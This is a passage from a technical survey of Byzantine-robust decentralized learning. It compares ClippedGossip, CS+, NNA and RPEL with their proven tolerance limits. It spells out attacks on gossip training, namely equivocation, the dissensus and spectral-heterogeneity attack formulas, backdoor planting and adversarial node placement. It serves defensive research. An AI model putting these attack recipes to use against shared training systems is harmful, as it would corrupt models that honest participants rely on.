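Clip shortens any difference longer than the radius τ_i to that length.

Suppose a node at 0 has honest neighbours at 1 and 1.2 and a Byzantine neighbour at 1,000, and gives each of them, and itself, a weight of 1/4. Plain gossip moves the node to about 250. If it clips at a radius of 1.5, the 1,000 counts as 1.5 and the node moves to 3.7/4, or 0.925. It would have moved to 0.55 if it had kept the Byzantine neighbour's weight for itself. The attacker has therefore shifted it by 0.375, which is the weight times the radius and the most that any message could shift it.

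The nodes can set these weights without a coordinator. Two neighbours tell each other how many neighbours they have, and both give their link a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the larger number. A Byzantine node can lie about its number, but a node with three neighbours will never give their link a weight above 1/4.

The radius is harder to choose. A large one gives attackers more room, while a small one shortens honest models too. Let δ_i be the Byzantine weight around node i, and let S_i be the weighted sum of its squared distances to its honest neighbours. The attackers can move the node by at most δ_i · τ. Clipping an honest model at distance a loses a − τ, which is less than a²/τ, so the honest losses add up to at most S_i/τ. These two limits are equal when

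τ_i² = S_i / δ_i

In their proofs, He and colleagues use this radius with expected squared distances in S_i. In the example, S_i is (1 + 1.44)/4 = 0.61 and δ_i is 1/4, so the radius is 1.56.

### How fast the honest nodes come together

Suppose each honest node ignored its Byzantine neighbours and added their weight to its own. He and colleagues define the spectral gap γ by how much one round of plain gossip with these adjusted weights, written W̃, then brings the honest values x closer to their average x̄:

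‖W̃x − x̄‖ ≤ (1 − γ) · ‖x − x̄‖

When all three nodes in the line A – B – C were honest, their distance from the average shrank by a third in each round after the first, so γ is 1/3 for that network. γ is 0 if the honest nodes are disconnected, and 1 if all of them are linked directly with equal weights. It is the same quantity as Yang and Ghaderi's spectral gap.

Let ρ² be the honest models' average squared distance from their average, and let h be the number of honest nodes. He and colleagues proved that after one round of ClippedGossip,

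(1/h) · Σ_i E‖x_i(t+1) − x̄(t)‖² ≤ (1 − γ + c · √δmax)² · ρ²

where δmax is the largest Byzantine weight around any honest node and c is a constant. Gossip shrinks the distance by a fraction γ, while attackers can undo up to c · √δmax of that. The theorem therefore guarantees progress only if γ is the larger of the two. If the honest nodes already agree, ρ is 0 and the attackers can't separate them. Until then, the attackers can also move the honest average itself, so the nodes may agree on a value that is somewhat wrong.

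In the proof c² is 32, so the guarantee requires

δmax < γ²/32

This condition is so strict that even in a fully connected network, attackers must hold less than about 3% of the weight around each node. He et al. give a gap of 0.35 with 10% attackers as a case where ClippedGossip is provably robust, but the constant in their proof allows only about 0.4% attackers at that gap.

For training, each node takes a gradient step with momentum, sends the resulting model to its neighbours, and then runs one clipped round. If δmax is small enough compared with γ², the average squared gradient falls to the same order as in Yang and Ghaderi's guarantee:

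δmax · ζ² / γ²

This error floor disappears if there are no attackers or if the honest nodes' gradients match (ζ² = 0). Otherwise more training doesn't remove it, and halving the spectral gap makes it four times as high. In a fully connected network, the main term in the convergence rate is the same as with a trusted server, so most of the disadvantage of having no server comes from missing links.

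### Two worlds that look the same

Part of this drawback is unavoidable, as He et al. show with a dumbbell network. It has two cliques, A and B, which are groups where every node is linked to every other, and one link joins them. He et al. add one Byzantine node with one link to each clique.

Every node in A holds 0, and the goal is to compute the average of all honest values. The Byzantine node acts as a member of a third clique and simulates all its members, which follow the protocol. From inside A, there appear to be two other cliques, one whose nodes all hold 0 and one whose nodes all hold 1.

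| | Value | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clique A | 0 | real | real |
| Clique behind A's first link | 0 | real | simulated |
| Clique behind A's second link | 1 | simulated | real |
| Correct average | | 0 | 0.5 |

The nodes in A receive exactly the same messages in both worlds, so they must give the same answer in both. That answer is at least 0.25 away from the correct average in one of the worlds. More rounds or a better filter can't help, because the messages would still be the same in both worlds.

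The attacker needs only two links. With 1,000 nodes in each clique, the network has about a million links, yet the error is just as large as in a small network. Such a network would seem almost perfectly safe if judged only by the number of attackers.

The two-worlds proof depends on a Sybil attack, in which the Byzantine node invents the members of the third clique. It is therefore consistent with the result of Lamport and colleagues, whose signed protocol works on any network where the honest nodes are connected, because that protocol requires every node to know who the other participants are. With that knowledge, clique A could check whether the third clique's members exist, and the Byzantine node could contribute only its own value. He and colleagues rule out signatures because a sparse network may have no shared list of participants, and because signed agreement needs communication that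 grows with the square of the number of nodes. Their result is a stronger warning for open networks than for a company with a register of its own machines.

### Robust rules that block honest information

The dumbbell network causes problems even when every node is honest. In an experiment by He and colleagues, each clique had ten nodes, with the handwritten digits 0 to 4 in clique A and 5 to 9 in clique B. They meant the network to represent cases such as two continents that have dense internal networks but are linked only by an undersea cable. They measured the accuracy of clique A's average model.

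With the geometric median, the trimmed mean and UBAR, accuracy stalled at 50%, about what a model can reach if it has learned only half the digits. ClippedGossip was about as accurate as plain gossip. When both cliques had all ten digits, the other rules also did well, because clique A could learn every digit from its own data.

Only one node in A receives a model from B. That model has learned other digits, so it looks like an outlier, and the models from the node's own clique outnumber it nine to one. The robust rules therefore discard the only information about the missing digits. The same happened with W-MSR, when two groups of five nodes stayed at 0 and 10 forever. If those nodes instead clipped at a radius of 1 and gave the joining link a weight of 1/6, the gap between the groups would close slowly, at first by about 0.07 per round.

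He and colleagues tried two remedies for the other rules: a second, randomly placed link between the cliques, and bucketing. In bucketing, a node randomly pairs the models it has received, averages each pair and applies its robust rule to the averages. Averaging a distant model with a nearby one makes it look less extreme.

| Rule | No remedy | Bucketing | Second link | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
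| Geometric median | 50% | about 1 point better | 50% | above 50% |
| Trimmed mean | 50% | above 50%, but behind ClippedGossip | 50% | above 50% |
| UBAR | 50% | almost unchanged | 50% | above 50% |

The second link raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286, and both ClippedGossip and plain gossip converged faster. If nothing else changed, a rise of this size would also lower ClippedGossip's error floor by a factor of about 3.4. But the link didn't help the other three rules when they were used on their own, because they could discard the model that arrived over it too. He et al. recommend adding random links to poorly connected networks, but this works only if the aggregation rule doesn't discard the models that arrive over those links.

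Giving all nodes similar data doesn't fully solve the problem either. On CIFAR-10, again without attackers, the average model within each clique reached over 80% accuracy with the geometric median or the trimmed mean. The average over both cliques reached less than 30%, because the cliques had settled on two different models. With ClippedGossip, the overall average was at least as good as the average within either clique.

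### Tests with two attackers

He and colleagues also tested two less extreme networks, each with two Byzantine nodes and different data at each honest node. The first was a small-world network of ten honest nodes, built by linking each node to its two nearest neighbours and then moving a few links at random. Its spectral gap was 0.084. The second was a torus, a three-by-three grid of honest nodes that wraps around at its edges, with a spectral gap of 0.131.

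The attacks included inner-product manipulation, ALIE, label flipping and bit flipping. ClippedGossip was consistently the most accurate, with the geometric median second. The rules generally did better on the torus, which has the larger gap. The geometric median had failed on the dumbbell even without an attacker, so its good result here shows how much its performance depends on the network.

The contraction theorem can't explain ClippedGossip's success in these tests, because in networks this small one Byzantine neighbour has hundreds of times more weight than γ²/32 allows. The method evidently works far outside the conditions of its guarantee, at least against these attacks, but each result on handwritten digits comes from a single training run.

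Another test attached eleven Byzantine nodes to a ring of five honest ones, so that one honest node had three Byzantine neighbours and two honest ones. The trimmed mean and the geometric median always failed, whereas ClippedGossip withstood the attacks. However, the honest nodes had similar data and used a clipping radius of only 0.1, so a node that trained alone might also have done well. The test therefore shows that ClippedGossip limits the damage, but not that the nodes gained from collaborating.

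### A radius that no node can compute

The proven radius depends on S_i, which includes only distances to honest neighbours. To calculate it, a node would have to know which neighbours are honest, and Gaucher and colleagues object that this breaks the basic assumption of the problem. A node with this knowledge could ignore the attackers. In the example with neighbours at 1, 1.2 and 1,000, a node that mistook the neighbour at 1,000 for honest and the one at 1.2 for Byzantine would calculate a radius of 1,000 and clip nothing.

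He and colleagues offer a practical substitute, in which the node treats the models closest to its own as honest. Starting with its own model, it adds the nearest ones until their total weight reaches 1 − δmax, and then sets

τ_i² = Σ W(i,j) · ‖x_i − x_j‖²

where the sum runs over the models it has selected. The node still needs an upper limit on the Byzantine weight, but not the attackers' identities. In the example the radius is 0.78, half the theoretical value, because the formula no longer divides by the Byzantine weight. He and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute is generally smaller and slows convergence a little.

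He and colleagues tested the substitute radius on a dumbbell with five honest nodes and one Byzantine node in each clique. It did well against bit flipping, label flipping and ALIE, but so did fixed radii from 0.1 to 10, and they conclude that the results aren't very sensitive to the choice. Gaucher and colleagues call the radius "a very sensitive parameter" and note that no theory supports the substitute. The two views may be compatible, since none of the three attacks was designed to exploit the radius or the weak link between the cliques.

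By default, the tests on handwritten digits used a fixed radius of 1 instead of either formula. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) note in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* that no fixed radius can meet their definition of robustness. For example, with a Byzantine weight of 1/4 and a radius of 1, attackers can push a node by 0.25 in every round, even after all honest nodes have agreed.

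An adaptive radius avoids this but can again block the link between two clusters. If the groups are at 0 and 10 and each node allows for one Byzantine neighbour, the nearest models to the node at 0 on the joining link are all at 0. Its adaptive radius is therefore 0, and it ignores the other group, as it did under W-MSR. In real training, the models within a group differ slightly, so some information would get through, but the node still cannot tell a lone honest neighbour from an attacker.

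A node can also compute the radius in Gaucher and colleagues' own rule, which clips two neighbours for every Byzantine one the node allows for. If the node at 0 allows for one, it clips the 1,000 and the 1.2 at a radius of 1.2 and moves to 0.85. In a follow-up, they extended the rule to weighted links and proved a bound on its squared error that is half the one they proved for He and colleagues' theoretical radius, even though that radius requires knowing who is honest. Their analysis also gives a sharper threshold for how many attackers a network can tolerate. But the rule clips honest neighbours even when there are no attackers, and it would also leave the groups at 0 and 10 stuck.

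Gaucher and colleagues compared the two practical rules in a fully connected network of 20 nodes. The rule from He and colleagues did better when the Byzantine nodes did nothing harmful, but worse under the most damaging attack, which suggests that it clips too little. The follow-up compared them on two cliques of 13 honest nodes, with many more links between the cliques than in a dumbbell. An attack aimed at the weakest part of the network disrupted ClippedGossip, while the newer rule resisted it well. Both papers tested versions of the substitute with a larger radius than the formula above gives, so these results may overstate its weakness.

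## How many attackers a network can bear

ClippedGossip withstood far more attackers in tests than its proof covers. In 2025, Gaucher and colleagues looked for the real limit in terms of b, the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest node, and μ2, the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network. They found that a guarantee based on these two numbers is possible only if 2b < μ2. Their practical rule, CS+, has a guarantee whenever 4b < μ2.

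### Algebraic connectivity

The Laplacian is a matrix that, for each node i, adds up the weighted differences w_ij · (x_i − x_j) between its value and those of its neighbours j, where w_ij is the weight of the link. In the line A – B – C, with values 0, 3 and 9 and weights of 1, the sums are −3 for A, (3 − 0) + (3 − 9) = −3 for B, and 6 for C. Gossip subtracts a fraction η of each node's sum from its value. With η = 1/3, the nodes move to 1, 4 and 7, as in the first gossip example.

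The Laplacian multiplies some patterns of values by a constant, called an eigenvalue. In the line, it multiplies (1, 1, 1) by 0, (1, 0, −1) by 1 and (1, −2, 1) by 3. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because nodes that agree have no differences. The next, μ2, belongs to the pattern that gossip removes most slowly. Each round multiplies that pattern by 1 − ημ2, which is 2/3 here.

Equivalently, μ2 is the smallest possible value of

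Σ w_ij · ‖x_i − x_j‖² / Σ ‖x_i − x̄‖²

where the upper sum runs over the links and the lower one over the nodes. This explains why a network that is easy to cut has a small μ2. Take two fully connected groups of five nodes, joined by one link, and set one group to 1 and the other to −1. Only the joining link contributes to the upper sum, so the ratio is 4/10 and μ2 can't exceed 0.4. Its exact value is about 0.30.

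If 20 nodes all have links to one another, μ2 is 20. A hypercube does much worse, with a μ2 of 2 however large it is. Even with 1,024 nodes, where each node has ten neighbours, μ2 is only 2. The nodes of a hypercube are strings of zeros and ones, and a link joins any two strings that differ in one place. Half the nodes start with 0 and half with 1, and μ2 stays at 2 because each node has only one neighbour in the other half.

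### A robust sum of differences

In Gaucher and colleagues' general method, robust gossip, each node keeps its own value and adds up its differences from its neighbours with a robust rule F:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) − η · F(x_i(t) − x_j(t) for all neighbours j)

If F is the plain weighted sum, this is ordinary gossip. Many older defences instead apply a robust rule to the neighbours' models. On a sparse network, such a rule estimates the average of a neighbourhood, which may be far from the average of the whole network.

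Write z_j for the difference from neighbour j. F is a (b, ρ)-robust sum if, whichever neighbours are Byzantine, as long as their total weight is at most b,

‖F − Σ w_j z_j‖² ≤ ρ · b · Σ w_j ‖z_j‖²

with both sums over the honest neighbours only. A smaller ρ is better. If all honest neighbours already agree with the node, the right side is 0 and the attackers can't move it at all.

CS+, described in the ClippedGossip section, clips two neighbours for each of the b Byzantine neighbours a node allows for. With weights of 1, it shortens every difference longer than the 2b-th largest to that length, then adds up the results. Nearest-neighbour averaging (NNA), a simpler rule that Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed for fully connected networks, drops the b largest differences and keeps the rest.

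Suppose a node allows for one Byzantine neighbour. Its four honest neighbours contribute differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which sum to 10, and the attacker contributes −3.9. NNA drops the honest 4 and keeps the attacker's −3.9, so it gets 2.1, which is off by 7.9. CS+ clips at 3.9, the second largest length, which only reduces the 4 to 3.9, so it gets 6, which is off by 4.

Gaucher and colleagues proved that ρ is 2 for CS+ and 4 for NNA. The lowest possible value is 1, and CS+ would reach it if the honest neighbours it clips always had a total weight of exactly b. But attackers can avoid being clipped by sending values close to the node's own, and then all the clipped neighbours, with a total weight of up to 2b, are honest. A rule with access to the honest neighbours' identities can set its radius to avoid this loss. As of 2025, it was an open question whether a practical rule can also reach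 ρ = 1.

### The guarantee

Let V be the average squared distance of the h honest values from their average x̄. If 2ρb < μ2 and η is at most 1/μmax, where μmax is the Laplacian's largest eigenvalue, one round of robust gossip ensures that

(1/h) · Σ ‖x_i(t+1) − x̄(t)‖² ≤ (1 − η · (μ2 − 2ρb)) · V

The proof compares how strongly gossip pulls the nodes together with how much error attackers can cause. The squared differences across honest links determine the strength of the pull and limit the error. In a well-connected network, the same amount of disagreement produces a stronger pull, so the network can tolerate more error. If neighbours set their link's weight from their numbers of neighbours, as in ClippedGossip, η = 1/2 is always small enough, so nodes don't need μmax.

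With CS+, the condition becomes 4b < μ2, assuming that every message arrives on time. If nodes instead stop waiting once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b, Gaucher and colleagues' simplest bound requires 8b < μ2. For 20 fully connected honest nodes, the number of attackers that CS+ provably tolerates then drops from 4 to 2.

### Why 2b must stay below μ2

For the converse, Gaucher and colleagues require only that an algorithm bring the honest nodes closer, on average, to their original average by some fixed fraction. They proved that if μ2 is at most 2b, no algorithm can guarantee even this on every network with those values of μ2 and b.

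The proof uses three cliques, C1, C2 and C3, each with m nodes. Every node is also linked to k nodes in each of the other two cliques. One clique is entirely Byzantine, but the honest nodes don't know which.

1. Suppose C1 holds 0, C2 reports 0 and C3 reports 10. If C3 is the Byzantine clique, the honest nodes already agree and have no error to reduce, so any move by C1 would break the promise. C1 can't rule this out, so it has to stay at 0.
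2. Now suppose C1 holds 0, C2 holds 10, and both are honest. C3 tells C1 that it holds 0 and tells C2 that it holds 10. Each honest clique sees another clique that agrees with it, so neither moves.

Every honest node has k Byzantine neighbours, so b = k. The honest nodes form two cliques, and each node is linked to k nodes in the other clique, which gives μ2 = 2k. The attack works regardless of how many honest neighbours a node has. With m = 1,000 and k = 1, for example, it works even though each honest node has 1,000 honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour.

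This is the three-node argument from agreement theory with cliques in place of nodes. It depends on equivocation. If C3 had to report 0 to everyone, C2 would know that the honest average was 5, whichever other clique was lying, and could move to that value.

The same construction shows that the limit holds for a hypercube. Here it has three copies of a 512-node hypercube, with each node linked to its counterparts in the other two copies. If one copy is Byzantine, the other two form an honest hypercube of 1,024 nodes, each with one Byzantine neighbour, and the attack on the three cliques works here too.

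A particular network may still tolerate more attackers than the theorem suggests. If exactly one node in a 1,024-node hypercube is Byzantine, then b is 1 and μ2 is below 2, so the condition fails. But any two honest nodes have ten separate routes between them, and the attacker can be on at most one of them. If the honest nodes know the layout and that there is only one attacker, they can relay each value over all ten routes, accept the version that arrives by most of them, and then take a trimmed mean. This requires many more messages, but it works because the nodes use information that μ2 and b leave out.

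The table gives the largest number of Byzantine neighbours per honest node that satisfies each condition when all weights are 1.

| Honest part of the network | μ2 | 2b < μ2 | 4b < μ2 (CS+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nodes, all linked | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Two cliques of 13, with 8 links per node between them | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Hypercube of any size | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of five, one joining link | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

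Each node in the second network has 20 honest neighbours, one more than in the first, but the network can bear fewer attackers because it is easier to cut in two. On this network, Gaucher and colleagues found that CS+ resisted an attack that disrupted ClippedGossip. In these tests, which used 1 to 11 Byzantine neighbours per node, NNA failed before the theoretical limit. The researchers ran each training setting only once, but repeated a simpler averaging test with six random seeds.

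These conditions are hard to check in advance because μ2 depends on which nodes are Byzantine. The same network may meet the conditions if the attackers are spread out and violate them if the attackers choose their positions.

### Earlier guarantees on the same scale

In a fully connected network, the condition 2b < μ2 means that fewer than a third of all nodes may be Byzantine. This is the same limit as in agreement theory, so the proofs can be compared directly.

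| Method | Attackers tolerated by 20 honest nodes | By 1,000 honest nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any method | 9 | 499 |
| CS+ | 4 | 249 |
| NNA | 2 | 124 |
| ClippedGossip, original proof | 0 | 30 |
| IOS | 0 | 3 |

CS+ tolerates any share of attackers below a fifth, and NNA any share below a ninth. For IOS, which repeatedly discards the model farthest from the average, the tolerated share shrinks as the network grows, because the condition for its guarantee includes the square root of the number of honest nodes. Gaucher and colleagues' analysis also raises ClippedGossip's tolerated share to that of NNA, but only with the theoretical clipping radius, which no node can compute. The table ranks methods by the share they are proven to tolerate, and a method that ranks low can still do well in practice.

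### Agreement at the price of drift

In plain gossip, whatever one node gains over a link, its neighbour loses, so the average never changes. Gaucher and colleagues used this fact in their 2024 paper to derive clipping from the dual approach to optimisation. In this approach, each node keeps its own copy of the model, and linked nodes must have equal copies. A multiplier on each link keeps a running total of the disagreement between the two nodes. For averaging, gradient descent on these multipliers is the same as gossip. Clipping then limits how much a link can carry per round.

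If the whole network uses one clipping radius, both ends of a link clip equally, so the average stays fixed when there are no attackers. But the honest nodes may never agree. Suppose one honest node holds 1, all the others hold 0, and the attackers control more links than the first node has to honest neighbours. A safe radius must clip at least as many links as the attackers control. If the attackers report the same values as their neighbours, the only links between different values are those from the first node to its honest neighbours, which are fewer than the number that must be clipped. The radius therefore drops to 0, and no node changes its value.

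CS+ lets each node choose its own clipping radius. The honest nodes then converge, but their average can drift even without an attack, because one end of a link may clip a difference that the other accepts in full. Attackers can add to this drift in every round. Gaucher and colleagues proved that the squared drift in one round is at most 2ρbη · V. V shrinks as the nodes converge, which limits further drift but does not reverse earlier drift.

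For 20 fully connected honest nodes using CS+, with V now the spread at the start, their formulas give these upper limits.

| Attackers | Average squared error after one round | Rounds until the spread is below 1% of V | Squared drift after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 V | 3 | 0.65 V |
| 2 | 0.4 V | 6 | 3.0 V |
| 3 | 0.6 V | 10 | 12 V |
| 4 | 0.8 V | 21 | 72 V |

A node that ignored everyone would have an average squared error of V. One round of gossip is therefore always an improvement, but with two or more attackers the theory allows repeated rounds to leave the nodes in close agreement on a value worse than the ones they started with. The actual drift may be much smaller, since the proof assumes that every round's shift is as large as possible and in the same direction.

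Training needs both agreement and accuracy. Let γ be μ2/μmax, a different definition of the spectral gap from the one in the ClippedGossip section, and let a be 2ρb/μ2. With one gossip round per gradient step, Gaucher and colleagues' bound on the average squared gradient levels off at the order of ζ²/(γ²(1 − a)²). If nodes instead run on the order of 1/(γ(1 − a)) rounds between gradient steps, the bound falls to the order of

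a · ζ² / (γ · (1 − a)²)

With γ = 0.1 and a = 0.2, the floor is about 50 times lower but takes roughly 12 times as many messages to reach, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The extra rounds help most when the network is poorly connected and the attackers have little weight.

### Adding links

A network's designers can raise μ2 by adding links in the right places. Two cliques with k evenly arranged links per node between them have μ2 = 2k, so CS+ can tolerate one Byzantine neighbour per node if k is 3. For cliques of 1,000 nodes, this takes 3,000 links between the cliques, compared with about a million inside them.

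But μ2 can't be much larger than the smallest number of honest neighbours that any node has, which follows from setting one node to 1 and all the others to 0 in the formula for μ2. CS+ therefore needs roughly four honest neighbours for every Byzantine one, however the links are arranged. In one test, Gaucher and colleagues linked 20 honest nodes at random and gave each four Byzantine neighbours. The guarantee for CS+ would require μ2 > 16 there, so each honest node would need links to at least 16 of the other 19.

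Random links also give some honest nodes many more Byzantine neighbours than average. Suppose 1,000 honest and 100 Byzantine nodes form each possible link with a probability of 10%. An honest node has on average 100 honest neighbours and 10 Byzantine ones, but the honest node with the most Byzantine neighbours will have about 20, and the one with the fewest honest neighbours only about 70. CS+ would need μ2 > 80, which this network can't reach, even though only 9% of its nodes are Byzantine.

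### Drawing new neighbours every round

In RPEL, the method from *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, each node requests models from a new random set of peers in every round. Attackers therefore gain nothing by choosing their position in the network, and a node that draws many attackers keeps them for only one round. But the aggregation rule must still tolerate the largest number of attackers that any honest node draws in any round.

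The paper calls the share of Byzantine models in this worst draw the effective adversarial fraction. With 100 nodes, 10 of them Byzantine, and 15 requests per node, the worst draw in simulations of 200 rounds contained 7 attackers. The node adds its own model to the 15 it receives, so the rule has to withstand 7 false inputs out of 16, or 44%, when only 10% of the network is Byzantine. RPEL still reached very high accuracy on handwritten digits against the three attacks tested.

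In simulations with 100,000 nodes, a tenth of them Byzantine, 30 requests per node were enough to keep an honest majority in every draw for 200 rounds. That comes to about 3 million models per round, compared with 10 billion if every node contacted every other. On a fixed network where attackers choose their positions, each honest node would need at least 20,001 neighbours to be sure of an honest majority. With 30 requests per node, however, the binomial formula gives a chance of about 6% that some honest node draws a Byzantine majority at some point in the 200 rounds.

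An honest majority isn't enough for the convergence proof either. The proof requires the rule's squared error to be less than a sixth of the variance among the honest models it receives. No rule can ensure this if an eighth or more of the models are Byzantine. Suppose 2 of 16 models are at 1 and 14 are at 0. The rule must return 0, because the two at 1 may be Byzantine. But if those two are honest and two of the others are Byzantine, the honest average is 1/7, and the squared error is exactly a sixth of the honest variance. The main tests on digits and small images had effective Byzantine fractions between 15% and 44%, so the proof doesn't cover their good results.

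The paper also compared RPEL with CS+, ClippedGossip and a version of NNA on fixed random networks that exchanged the same number of models. RPEL was more accurate, especially when nodes had few neighbours, and it was consistently ahead when measured by the least accurate honest node. Part of the gap may come from the settings, because the fixed-network methods had to allow for as many Byzantine neighbours as RPEL's worst draw. If that number is 7, CS+ clips 14 differences, and a node with fewer than 14 neighbours would ignore all of them.

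Sensors that reach only nearby sensors can't draw new neighbours, so the limits set by μ2 still apply to them.

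## Attacks that keep honest nodes apart: equivocation, dissensus and spectral heterogeneity

Most attacks on training push the model in a bad direction. On a network, attackers can also stop the honest nodes from agreeing. No node sees all the messages, so an attacker can send each neighbour a different model, chosen to cancel what that neighbour learns from the others.

### Equivocation in training

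Suppose honest nodes A and B hold 0 and 1. They are linked to each other and to one Byzantine node, and each gives all three values a weight of 1/3. If the Byzantine node has to send both the same value x, both compute (0 + 1 + x)/3. They agree after one round, though perhaps on a bad value.

If the attacker can equivocate, it can send −1 to A and 2 to B. A computes (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0 and B computes (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1, so neither moves. With −1.5 and 2.5, they would move to −0.17 and 1.17, further apart than they started. The −1 and B's honest 1 are equally far from A's own value, so A can't tell from distance alone which of the two is false.

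When every node can communicate directly with every other, reliable broadcast prevents equivocation, and signatures let the group ban a sender that signs conflicting messages, but both generate heavy traffic. On a sparse network, two nodes that receive conflicting messages may have no direct link, so the evidence has to travel through other nodes, which may not have the sender's key.

### Dissensus

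He and colleagues turned this kind of cancellation into a general attack called dissensus. Every Byzantine neighbour of honest node i sends it the value

x_i − (ε/δ_i) · Σ W(i,k) · (x_k − x_i)

where the sum runs over the node's honest neighbours and δ_i is the Byzantine weight around it. The sum is the distance that the honest neighbours would move the node, and ε sets the strength of the attack. Under plain gossip, the node moves only 1 − ε times as far as it should. It covers half the distance if ε is 0.5 and stays still if ε is 1. If ε is 1.5, it moves away from its honest neighbours.

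For example, suppose an honest node at 0 has two honest neighbours at 1 and one Byzantine neighbour, and gives each of them, and itself, a weight of 1/4. The honest neighbours would move the node to 0.5, but the Byzantine neighbour can keep it at 0 by sending −2. If the node clips at a radius of 1, the −2 counts as −1 and the node moves to 0.25, half as far as it would without the attack.

Clipping helps less when there are more attackers. With two Byzantine neighbours and equal weights of 1/5, each attacker only has to send −1 to keep the node at 0, and clipping at 1 leaves that message unchanged.

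The zero-sum attack, an older attack by Peng and Ling, makes the values a node receives from its neighbours add up to zero, whatever the node's own value is. It can also stop the node from learning anything from its neighbours, but its messages are easier to spot. If all the values in the first example were 10 higher, a dissensus attacker would send 8, only 2 away from the node's own value, while a zero-sum attacker would send −22.

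He and colleagues describe dissensus as an attack unique to decentralized learning. The false pulls sum to zero across all honest nodes, so they would have no effect on a server that averaged everything. He and colleagues say the pulls also have no effect in a fully connected network, but there only the honest nodes' average is unaffected, and individual nodes can still be moved. The attacker still holds A and B at 0 and 1, even though both have links to everyone.

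They tested the attack on four honest nodes, two at 0 and two at 200, with two Byzantine nodes linked to the two in the middle. Even with ε at only 0.05, the median and the ordinary trimmed mean failed to bring the honest nodes closer together. ClippedGossip did better, and its error grew almost in proportion to δmax/γ². However, it used the theoretical clipping radius, which nodes cannot compute in practice.

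He and colleagues trained models on a dumbbell network of 11 honest nodes and up to three attackers, with ε set to 1.5. They adjusted the link weights to raise the Byzantine weight to as much as one half while keeping the spectral gap fixed. ClippedGossip's accuracy fell as the Byzantine weight rose. At high Byzantine weights, the two cliques settled on different models, so the model averaged over all honest nodes was worse than the average within either clique. With the trimmed mean and the geometric median, the cliques settled on different models even without attackers.

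### Spectral heterogeneity

The dissensus attack is designed to increase the differences between neighbours in the next round. Gaucher and colleagues call this short-sighted, because gossip may soon remove those differences. Their attack, spectral heterogeneity, targets the disagreement that gossip removes most slowly.

If three nodes in a line, A – B – C, hold the values 0, 3 and 9, their differences from the average are −4, −1 and 5. These differences can be split into two patterns.

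| | A | B | C | What one round of gossip removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends against each other | −4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | One third |
| Middle against the ends | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Everything |
| Sum | −4 | −1 | 5 | |

A dissensus attacker pushes the nodes in proportion to their Laplacian sums, which are −3, −3 and 6. These sums equal the first pattern plus three times the second, which means that much of the push goes into disagreement that disappears in the next round. A spectral attacker pushes the nodes in proportion to −4.5, 0 and 4.5, which does not move B and drives A and C apart.

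The slowest pattern, called the Fiedler vector, belongs to the algebraic connectivity μ2. In a network of two cliques, its entries are positive in one clique and negative in the other. More generally, its signs split a network roughly where the links are fewest. The attackers push the nodes on each side of this split in opposite directions. To do so, they need to know the layout of the whole honest network and every honest model, whereas a dissensus attack on one node requires only the models and weights around that node.

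Gaucher and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, using their network of two cliques of 13 honest nodes. On this network, CS+ has a guarantee for up to three Byzantine neighbours per node, while geometric trimming, which extends NNA to sparse networks, has a guarantee for only one.

After 300 training steps, the spectral attack had done more damage to ClippedGossip, geometric trimming and IOS than dissensus or ALIE had. The fourth defence, CS+, was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues attribute the strength of the attack to the simple learning task, which left the network's connectivity as the main limit on robustness. On CIFAR-10, with two cliques of eight nodes, a change in training loss under either topology-based attack didn't always affect test accuracy.

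These tests were more demanding than many earlier ones because the attackers chose the size of their false messages separately for each honest node, to cause the largest possible error there. This matters most for trimming rules, because they remove messages that are too extreme, and training then continues as if nobody had attacked. A badly designed attack can therefore make a weak trimming rule look safe.

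### Backdoors and well-connected attackers

The damage also depends on which nodes the attackers control. Researchers have studied this mostly with attackers that send the same model to all their neighbours, so the results measure the effect of the attackers' position in the network without the effect of equivocation.

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks that plant a backdoor in a model. The model then works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a hidden trigger, such as a small mark in an image. Honest nodes can't detect a backdoor by watching their accuracy, and they pass it on when they share their models.

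In the main tests, 3 of 60 nodes were Byzantine and the models learned to read handwritten digits. The attackers took either random positions or positions that scored highly on a measure of connectedness. When the models had reached 90–93% accuracy, backdoor attacks from nodes with many links, or from bridges between groups, were generally about twice as successful as those from random positions. At 97% accuracy, the backdoor worked almost every time regardless of position. A good position mainly makes the attack work sooner, which matters if the nodes stop training early.

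Attackers who could see only 20% of the nodes, and had to choose positions among those, still got the backdoor to work 98% of the time at the end of training, compared with 99% for attackers who saw the whole network. Uneven data generally made the attack more effective, because fewer honest nodes had enough correctly labelled examples to counteract it.

Syros and colleagues found that scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links, were the most vulnerable. They attribute this to the hubs, but their scale-free network was also denser than the others, which could have let false models spread faster. It had about 19 links per node, compared with 12 in the small-world network and between 5 and 6 in the random one.

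With six attackers, the trimmed mean didn't stop the backdoor at all. It dropped only one value at each end, while the average node had more than one Byzantine neighbour. Clipping every update to the same length stopped the backdoor only when the limit was low enough to hurt accuracy too. Syros and colleagues set the limit for neighbours' updates ten times lower than for a node's own update. After 200 rounds, the backdoor never worked and accuracy was 96%. Like ClippedGossip, this defence relies on the node's trust in its own model, and it slows learning from honest neighbours as well as from attackers.

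### Spreading out or taking the hubs

The best-connected nodes are often close together, so attackers who take all of them may reach many of the same honest nodes. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, therefore tried spreading the attackers out. Their method picks attackers whose surrounding regions overlap as little as possible. A refined version also moves some attackers towards more central nodes, depending on the network.

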